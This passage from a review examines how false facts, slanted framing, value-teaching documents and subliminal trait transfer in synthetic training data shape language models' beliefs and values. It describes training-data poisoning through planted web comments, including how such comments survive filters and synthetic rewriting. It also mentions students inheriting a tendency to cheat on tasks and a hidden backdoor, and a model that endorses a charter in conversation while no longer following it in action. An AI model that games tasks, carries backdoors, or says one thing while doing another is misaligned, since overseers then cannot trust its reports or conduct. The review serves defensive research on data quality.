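| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 → 2.7 | 99.4 → 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 → 6.4 | 84.2 → 78.9 |

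After training on false statements, the eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. But in the game, they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements. Training on 4,000 false statements per country raised this difference to between 4.5 and 17.2 points in the six models tested with that many.

Training on false claims also caused mistakes other than repeating those claims. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the combined pattern may fit a third city best.

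The planted facts in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues affected practical tasks much more than Tian and Rizoiu's statements affected the game. The training text may explain the difference. Tian and Rizoiu used short statements built from five sentence templates, and in the runs with the two smallest models, the training text also kept 465 true statements about each targeted country. Slocum and colleagues used thousands of varied documents with supporting detail, and found that training on paraphrases alone affected direct answers much more than it affected related tasks. Synthetic textbooks and articles are more like the varied documents, so the small changes in the game shouldn't reassure a developer much.

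False text can also damage a model that still answers the direct question correctly. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. These cases accounted for 26 of the 63 rounds in which the smaller model switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 such rounds for the larger model. Two models trained on true statements would differ in this way in only about 3 and 1.5 rounds, respectively. The false text had made the wrong capital more probable, but still less probable than the true one.

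Checking a model for one specific wrong detail can also miss damage. In a study of posts about Australian bushfires, Tian and Rizoiu found that models could keep a false story after losing the false number attached to it.

### Correcting a model after training

If a developer discovers an error after training, further training on unrelated text may not remove it. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, a Qwen model started its answer with the false city for 121 of 165 prompts. After 2,048 more training steps on text that didn't mention the targeted countries, the number rose to 146.

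Training on the true facts restored the direct answers, but in one experiment it sharply reduced the models' accuracy in the game. The false capitals had replaced every true statement about 11 countries. After 2,048 steps of correction, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct tests, but their game accuracy was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Models that had first trained on true statements and then received the same correction scored 88.4%.

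The corrected models chose the false capitals in only 25 of 825 rounds, so they hadn't gone back to them. But their yes-or-no answers had become almost random. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0% of the others. Before the correction, the same models had scored 81.1% to 93.5% in the game. The correction therefore seems to have damaged their ability to use these facts in a new kind of question, and the false beliefs don't explain the loss.

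This result comes from three runs on one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. In a milder version, the true statements stayed in the training text alongside the false ones. Game accuracy then fell only from 88.8% to 82.7% after correction, and the corrected models sometimes did better and sometimes worse than their counterparts that had not trained on false statements. When the researchers tried a larger Llama model, correction also damaged the versions that had never trained on false statements, so that loss can't be attributed to the false text.

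Still, a developer who corrects a model should test whether it can both state the corrected fact and use it. Correcting the corpus before training avoids the problem.

### Why benchmarks can miss false beliefs

General benchmarks contain few questions about any particular planted error, so their scores may hardly change when a model learns one. Tian and Rizoiu tested Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Training the model on a false capital lowered its accuracy by 4.39 points, but training it on the true capital lowered accuracy almost as much. The difference was only 0.31 points, small enough to be due to chance, so the false content caused very little of the decline. Churina and colleagues found that false training text weakened commonsense reasoning but left scores on alignment tests largely unchanged.

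In medicine, an error that benchmarks miss could harm patients. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes a study in which small amounts of medical misinformation in training data could increase harmful outputs, while the models could still do well on common benchmarks. The paper recommends comparing models' outputs with biomedical knowledge bases. Alber and colleagues wrote in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 about attacks that put misinformation into medical models' training data. According to Tian and Rizoiu, Alber's team used a blinded clinical review to assess harm in generated passages. Such a review can reveal dangerous advice that multiple-choice questions don't cover.

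### How far this applies to accidental errors

The errors in all of these experiments were far more concentrated than a developer would expect in a synthetic corpus. Slocum and colleagues made half of their finetuning documents support one false story. In the Guess the Capital runs with the two smallest models, false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens at the main dose. Churina and colleagues trained on texts about only 52 subjects. In an ordinary corpus, an accidental error would be diluted by millions of unrelated documents and perhaps contradicted by correct statements of the same fact.

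The likely effect of an accidental error depends on how often it occurs and what else the corpus contains about the subject:

| Pattern of errors | Closest experiment | Likely effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of varied documents repeat one plausible error, and none contradicts it | Slocum and colleagues | It believes the error and uses it in related tasks. |
| Half of the statements about a fact share the same error | Churina and colleagues, Krestnikov | It gives the false answer a substantial share of the time. |
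| A tenth of the statements share the same error | Churina and colleagues | It usually keeps the correct answer, if it already knew it. |
| Many statements are wrong in different ways | Krestnikov | The correct answer is often the most probable one. |
| One document contains an error about an obscure subject | None of these | The model may not remember it at all. |

Slocum and colleagues used at least 500 documents in every test, so their results give little guidance about an error that appears in ten or fifty. They were also changing the beliefs of a model that had already been trained. A new model that has never encountered a subject might learn something false about it from fewer documents, because it has no existing belief to override. An accidental error might take more documents, because it may be a passing detail in an article about something else, while the planted documents focused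 on the false fact.

It's also uncertain whether the number of false documents or their share of the corpus matters more. In a corpus the size of FinePhrase, 10,000 documents would be less than 0.001% of the total. Krestnikov cites research on deliberate attacks which found that the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack to succeed is nearly constant across corpus sizes. If that also held for false facts, a larger corpus would offer little protection. That may not hold, because attackers coordinate their documents, and true statements about the same fact may outnumber an accidental error.

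Some accidental errors are also consistent, such as a false date that the generator has learned, or has copied from a source passage it uses many times. A second model trained on this text then learns the same error.

Checking may also change which kinds of error remain. A verifier with good evidence should catch many isolated errors but may pass every copy of an error it shares with the generator. The remaining errors could therefore be fewer but more consistent, so a low error rate after filtering doesn't guarantee a proportionally small effect on what the model believes. For this reason, it also helps to look for repeated errors before training.

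A developer could measure the effect in a small trial model. They could invent facts about fictional towns and place them in 10, 100 or 1,000 documents, some with contradictions and some without, then ask the trained model about the towns and give it tasks that depend on the invented facts. The results would show roughly how many copies of an error can appear before the model learns it, for that corpus and training method.

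## How slanted framing shapes a model's beliefs and values

A document can pass every claim check and still mislead its reader. Framing is the choice of wording, emphasis, causal account and omissions through which a writer presents facts. Suppose an article about Arden Bank contains the sentences below, and a verifier finds good evidence for every factual claim in them:

| Device | Sentence | What the article leaves out |
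|---|---|---|
| Loaded wording | "The bank admitted that it had reviewed its fees." | The review was routine, and the bank had announced it in advance. |
| Implied cause | "Soon after the fine, the chief executive left." | The executive had announced a retirement date a year earlier. |
| Selection | "The bank overcharged 40,000 customers, and the authority fined it $12 million." | The bank had repaid every customer before the fine. |
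| One side's view as fact | "The fine was long overdue." | Consumer groups held this view, while the bank and two former regulators disagreed. |

Splitting the article into claims could turn "admitted" into "said", lose the causal link implied by "soon after", and drop "long overdue" as an opinion, but the model still trains on the original wording.

### What models learned from posts about bushfires

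Tian and Rizoiu, who also ran the capital-guessing game, tested how a model learns a real misleading story. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, the police in New South Wales reported that 183 people faced legal action over fire-related offenses, some of them only cautions. The police had charged 24 people over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts misreported this as 183 arrests for arson.

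The researchers trained three copies of a small Qwen model on the misleading posts, three on corrected versions of them, and three on neutral background text. (The main text calls the model Qwen3.5, but the appendix specifies Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters.) The 100 misleading passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. The researchers then asked each trained model for 12 summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Ten of the requests didn't mention arson.

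| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers with a wrong number of people charged |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

Requests for a public briefing produced the arson story most often, in seven of nine answers. Only seven of the 15 false answers mentioned 183 arrests. Others mentioned 133, 18 or 13, so an auditor searching for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers. The corrected posts mostly prevented the false story, but the models trained on them still got the number wrong in half of their answers.

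To find out which part of the posts taught the false story, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately:

| Number in the passages | Wording | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving exactly 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 41.7% |
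| 183 | Arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Models learned the false account from the wording even when the number was correct. A program that compared only the numbers with the police report would pass the passages in the second row, although models trained on them gave the false account in 58.3% of answers. Models trained on the accurate wording described people as charged in at least half of their answers, while models trained on the arrest wording never did.

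Each row covers only 12 answers, so 58.3% is seven answers. But a separate set of 36 answers per row showed the same pattern, with 14 and 16 false answers after the arrest wording and none after the accurate wording. The study covers one story and one small model, and changing the wording also changed the length of the passages.

"Arrested for arson" is arguably false as well as slanted. A careful verifier could reject it by checking it against the police report, though a lenient one might treat an arrest and a charge as the same thing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that checking numbers isn't enough, but it doesn't show how much a model learns from slanted text in which every statement is true.

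Models can also keep a false impression after they stop repeating the number that created it. In an earlier test, the researchers asked the models how many people the police had charged, then checked whether each answer was above 50 and above 100. The true figure, 24, is below both. As training continued, the models trained on misleading posts answered 183 less often (from 22 of 48 replies to 3), but wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Many replies had changed from 183 to 133, which is still above both thresholds. Models trained on neutral text also ended with 68 wrong results, so the misleading posts can explain only part of the error.

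Giving the models the correct legal categories in the prompt removed the arson claim from all 12 answers in that test. So a user who already has the police report would be much less likely to be misled than one who only asks what happened.

### Political slant in training data

Real corpora contain slant that nobody added deliberately. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of open models and used classifiers to estimate each text's political leaning and its stance on particular issues. All the datasets leaned left. The stances in the data correlated strongly with those of the models. This was already true of most base models, which have been pretrained but not yet post-trained to be chat assistants.

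A correlation can't establish that the training text caused the models' opinions, since the same companies choose the data and every other part of the training. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared whose side the base and chat versions of seven models from the United States, France and China took in geopolitical events. The bias appeared in post-training, which suggests a cause other than the training text. The language of the prompt could amplify the bias.

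Both findings may be right, because a model could learn its views on domestic policy in pretraining and its views on foreign conflicts in later training. Base models have also had less training in answering multiple-choice questions, so any bias in them may be harder to detect. Developers use synthetic text in both stages, so they have reason to check it for slant in each.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about cause. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied what would happen if someone used automated accounts to post opinions in the comment sections of ordinary websites. They first estimated the chance that a comment planted on a random web page would reach a training corpus:

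$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

The first number is the share of pages with comments, the second is the share of planted comments that survive text extraction, and the third is the share of those that then pass the language and quality filters. The estimate comes from simulated comments and one public data pipeline. The rate of 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in that pipeline's corpus, which is 0.067%.

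The researchers then pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included short questions and answers favoring one company, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They tested whether each model gave a higher probability to a new sentence favoring that company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. These are the results for the largest model:

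| Share of training tokens that favor the company | Prefers the company, base model | Prefers the company, after finetuning as an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

One token in 100,000 was therefore enough to shift the base model by 11 points. But the planted text drew on only 40 short texts for each pair of companies, so even at the lowest rate, each one would have appeared hundreds of times in the largest model's training data. Finetuning on ordinary chats removed most of the effect in the larger models, while the smallest model kept about 40% of it at the highest rate.

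Many of the planted sentences were opinions, such as the claim that Citroën is the better brand for rough roads, so they might never reach a verifier. When Graf and colleagues put planted text through synthetic rewriting, about two thirds of the opinion claims survived, while cruder attacks made of unnatural text mostly disappeared. A developer who rephrases web pages may therefore turn a planted comment into clean prose that no longer looks like a comment. The researchers suggest removing comments before extracting the text, or flagging pages where anyone can post without an account.

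### Teaching values with documents

Three studies tested whether documents can change a model's values as well as its opinions about companies. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used stories, articles and textbook chapters about AIs that behave well or badly. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) used reports that presented concern for animals as part of competent decision-making. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) added short first-person comments to web documents without changing the original text. The comments judged the content by a written list of values.

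| Study | Models | Added text | Main result | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Synthetic documents, about 1% of tokens | Chose the harmful action in 45% of cases without added text, 9% with good examples and 51% with bad ones | 34% without added text, 9% with good examples |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Llama 3.1, 8 billion, already a chat model | About 3,000 documents | Scored 76.8% on a test of concern for animals, or 40.4% with questions and answers instead of documents | No significant difference after 5,000 unrelated examples |
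| Minder and colleagues | 1.7 billion and 3 billion, trained from scratch | Comments in about 10% of documents, 0.55% of tokens | The 3-billion model chose the risky option about 18 points less often than without comments | Weaker after training on chemistry, but still ahead |

These interventions were all deliberate and concentrated. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents for each of 2,671 test questions, so their main test closely resembled the training text. But on questions with no matching documents, good examples still lowered the rate of harmful choices from 40% to 6%, while bad examples had no effect.

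One of their comparisons does involve slant that nobody added deliberately. Removing most discussion of AI from the ordinary web text, about 9% of the documents, lowered the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 31%. This suggests that stories and warnings about dangerous AI make a model more likely to choose what the AI in such a story would do. The filter also reduced the models' general knowledge of AI, which may itself have changed their answers. The test offered two written choices, and models that pick the better one may still act differently on a real task.

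The comments in the persona study isolate the effect of framing better, because the facts in each document stayed the same. Models trained with the comments throughout pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while models trained without them ranked learning and creativity highest. In smaller trials, adding neutral summaries instead of comments had little effect on how well a model followed the list of values, so the judgments in the comments mattered more than the extra text.

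The animal documents would have failed a citation check, because the template used to generate them opened with a supposed finding from Berkeley and randomly chose which institution had "confirmed" it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh say that such appeals to authority were especially effective, but they give no figures. Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, found that credible sources did little to strengthen belief in planted facts. Models may learn values and facts differently in this respect, but a direct comparison is needed to find out.

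The comparison with questions and answers also has a large confound, because the document model was trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens and the question-and-answer model on 0.19 million. The researchers acknowledge that they can't attribute the difference to document format alone.

The choice of generator also affected how strongly the documents taught values. With identical templates, a model trained on documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for documents from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for documents from Grok 4 Fast. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also scored the trained models, so it may have favored answers that resembled its own writing. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

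### Whether the values last

The studies differ on whether values survive later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may matter, because they added documents to a finished chat model, while Tice and colleagues started with base models. The studies also differ on how early the text has to appear. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents only in the last 1% of training before the model became an assistant. Minder and colleagues found that comments added only near the end of pretraining made models harder to trick into answering harmful requests but didn't improve their choices in moral dilemmas.

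In the persona study, the change in those choices also depended on later training in the same style. The benefit shrank when the assistant's example answers didn't match the comments. Training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the values in every model, and mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples restored them.

Later training examples that conflict with the documents can weaken their effect more than unrelated examples do. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about an invented trading company whose dispatchers either follow a charter of fair rules or maximize profit. They then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, a model of about 110 billion parameters that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When they replaced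 only 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit, it followed the charter 13% of the time.

In conversation, this model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. A developer who asks a model about its values could therefore miss a large change in how it acts. Conversely, a few hundred examples might undo a slant from pretraining, if the developer knows which slant to look for.

Documents can also influence what a model learns from ambiguous examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical finetuning can adopt different values if they are first trained on different documents about how they should behave. A slant that seems to have no effect after pretraining could therefore still affect the model's values after finetuning.

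### Traits that pass through faithful text

Sometimes a model picks up a generator's trait from text that doesn't mention the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. In the original 2025 experiment, a teacher model was told to love owls and then wrote sequences of numbers. After training on these numbers, a student that started as a copy of the same model chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often.

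*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested whether this also happens with ordinary prose. The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A judge discarded every paraphrase that scored 0.95 or lower for fidelity, and another filter removed words related to the animal. The researchers then finetuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no favorite animal.

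| Teacher's favorite | Increase in the student's preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (could be chance) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

The content of the paraphrased sentences made almost no difference to how much the student's preference shifted. When the teacher that loved dolphins paraphrased sentences describing them as vicious bullies, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A second judge rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. A faithfulness check on synthetic documents works in much the same way, so these paraphrases would probably pass it too.

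The effect depends heavily on how the student trains. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning that leaves a model's original table of parameters $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Here $r$, the rank, sets the size of the small tables $A$ and $B$, and $\alpha$ scales the change. In experiments with number sequences, the effect was strongest at a middle rank, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters, and mostly disappeared when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed between training and testing. At rank 32, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the training instructions and 12.9% with none, compared with 8.9% before training.

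Developers usually train all the parameters in pretraining, so these results suggest that subliminal learning matters more for finetuning than for a large synthetic corpus. Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's finetuning service, whose training method isn't public, so their result may depend on LoRA too. They also used the same model as teacher and student, and earlier attempts with different models gave mixed results.

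Other experiments have found the effect in more settings. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a preference for tigers transferred through paraphrases in Llama 3.1, where Nief and colleagues had found no effect with numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight new tasks and presents a method for detecting and blocking it. The results varied by trait. In summarization, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, but one for giraffes didn't transfer at all. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students picked up a tendency to cheat on tasks and a backdoor (a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input), but small changes in the setup could prevent the transfer.

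If a reader can't find the trait in the text, a developer has to look for it in the generator. They can ask the generator about its preferences and values before it writes the corpus, and record which model wrote each document. Choosing a generator from a different family than the model being trained should also reduce the risk.

### Ways to check for slant

Visible slant is easier to look for, but finding it requires different checks from those for false claims. None of the studies above measured how well these checks would work on synthetic training documents, so a developer would have to test them on documents with a known slant.

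Most omissions in a synthetic document are harmless. To find the ones that matter, a developer could give one model the source and another the synthetic document, then ask both the same questions, such as whether Arden Bank's customers lost money. If the answers differ, a person can look for the missing fact. This method catches only slant that the generator added. If the source also omits that customers were repaid, the answers will match, so contested subjects need several sources from different sides.

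A developer can check an article for slant by having people with opposed views rate it. Some raters might think that the authority punishes banks too harshly, and others that it is too lenient. If both groups consider the article fair, it probably contains no obvious slant. The developer should look at each group's ratings separately, because an average can hide strong disagreement. On a scale from −3 (unfair to the bank) to 3 (unfair to the authority), ratings of −3 from one group and 3 from the other average to zero. The check can also fail if both groups share a false belief, or if one group objects to a true statement because it is unwelcome. Models could play the two roles more cheaply, but they may caricature each view.

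A developer can test a generator for slant by having it write an article again with the same facts but the parties' names swapped. If Arden Bank "admitted" an error but a popular charity "explained" the same one, the generator treats them differently. Graf and colleagues used a similar swap to test trained models. Their models trained without the planted text still preferred one company slightly more than half the time, so a developer needs a baseline before attributing a small preference to the corpus. A swap works best with invented or closely matched parties, because real ones often differ in ways that justify different descriptions.

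**Counting positions across the corpus.** One article arguing that the fine was too high does little harm, but 9,000 such articles against 1,000 on the other side could teach a model that the question is settled. A developer can classify the stance of a random sample and compare the totals, as Ceron and colleagues did for political text. With 400 articles, the margin of error for a position that half of them take is

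$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{400}} \approx 4.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

This leaves out the classifier's own mistakes, which could be larger. The sample should also reflect how often each document appears in training, since developers often repeat some documents more than others.

Developers who train a small trial model to test for repeated errors can also ask it for summaries and briefings, because these revealed the false story in the bushfire study.

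### How well people agree on framing

People agree much better on whether a text makes a specific claim than on whether it overstates something. Tian and Rizoiu had two annotators label 240 answers about the bushfires without knowing which training text had produced them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the annotators agreed, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each had assigned the same number of each label at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

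| Question about each answer | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does it assert arrests for arson? | 100% | 1.00 |
| Does it give a wrong number of people charged? | 100% | 1.00 |
| Does it blame an unsupported share of the fires on one cause? | 99.6% | 0.80 |
| Does it base advice on an unsupported premise? | 97.5% | 0.68 |
| Does it overstate anyone's legal status? | 90.8% | 0.56 |
| Does it respond to the request? | 52.5% | 0.12 |

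Agreement on legal status was 90.8%, but chance alone would have produced about 79%. The researchers considered those labels reliable enough only for illustration. They couldn't use the labels for whether an answer responded to the request, because the annotators disagreed on 114 of the 240.

These figures come from only two people, who judged short answers about one event and weren't chosen for having opposing views. Agreement on whether a long article is fair would probably be lower. A developer can increase agreement by asking specific questions instead of broad ones. For example, "Does the article mention that the bank repaid its customers?" should produce more agreement than "Is the article biased against the bank?"

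### What neutral text would be

Specific questions still require someone to decide which facts matter. An article could mention that Arden Bank repaid its customers, that it did so only after a lawsuit, that the lawsuit began before the authority acted, and that the authority had too few inspectors. Each addition changes how much blame the bank and the authority seem to deserve. No article can include everything, so any selection reflects a judgment about what readers need to know.

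Some people think neutrality is still a useful goal, because some selections of facts are clearly worse than others. For example, people on both sides of an argument about bank regulation could probably agree that an article about overcharged customers should mention that the bank repaid them. Others think calling a text neutral only hides the judgments behind it, so developers should state the values they used and let people challenge them.

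A rule for balancing a corpus doesn't settle the dispute, because every rule needs a standard:

| Rule | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Give each side equal space | A well-supported view and a fringe one would look equally credible. |
| Match public opinion | The right balance would depend on the country and the year, and the public can be wrong about facts. |
| Follow expert opinion | Experts can settle some factual questions, but not how much weight to give fairness or freedom. |
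| Leave the corpus as it is | The people who write most of the web would set the balance. |

The left-leaning result from Ceron and colleagues raises the same problem, because someone has to decide where the center is before a classifier can place a text to the left of it. Choosing a different center would change the result for the same corpus.

Leaving a subject out isn't neutral either. Tice and colleagues changed their models' choices by removing discussion of AI, and the models in the persona study ranked some values above others even without added comments. People may also disagree about what counts as slanted. The animal documents might look like a correction to someone who thinks ordinary text ignores animal suffering, and like propaganda to someone who gives animals less moral weight.

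Brazilek and Tidmarsh recommend that developers disclose such interventions and involve a range of groups in deciding which values to include. Disclosure would let outsiders see which values the developer chose, though it wouldn't settle who is right about animals. Developers can also attribute contested judgments. A verifier can check who held each view in a sentence like "Consumer groups called the fine long overdue, while the bank called it excessive," but the sentence still reflects a choice of whom to quote.
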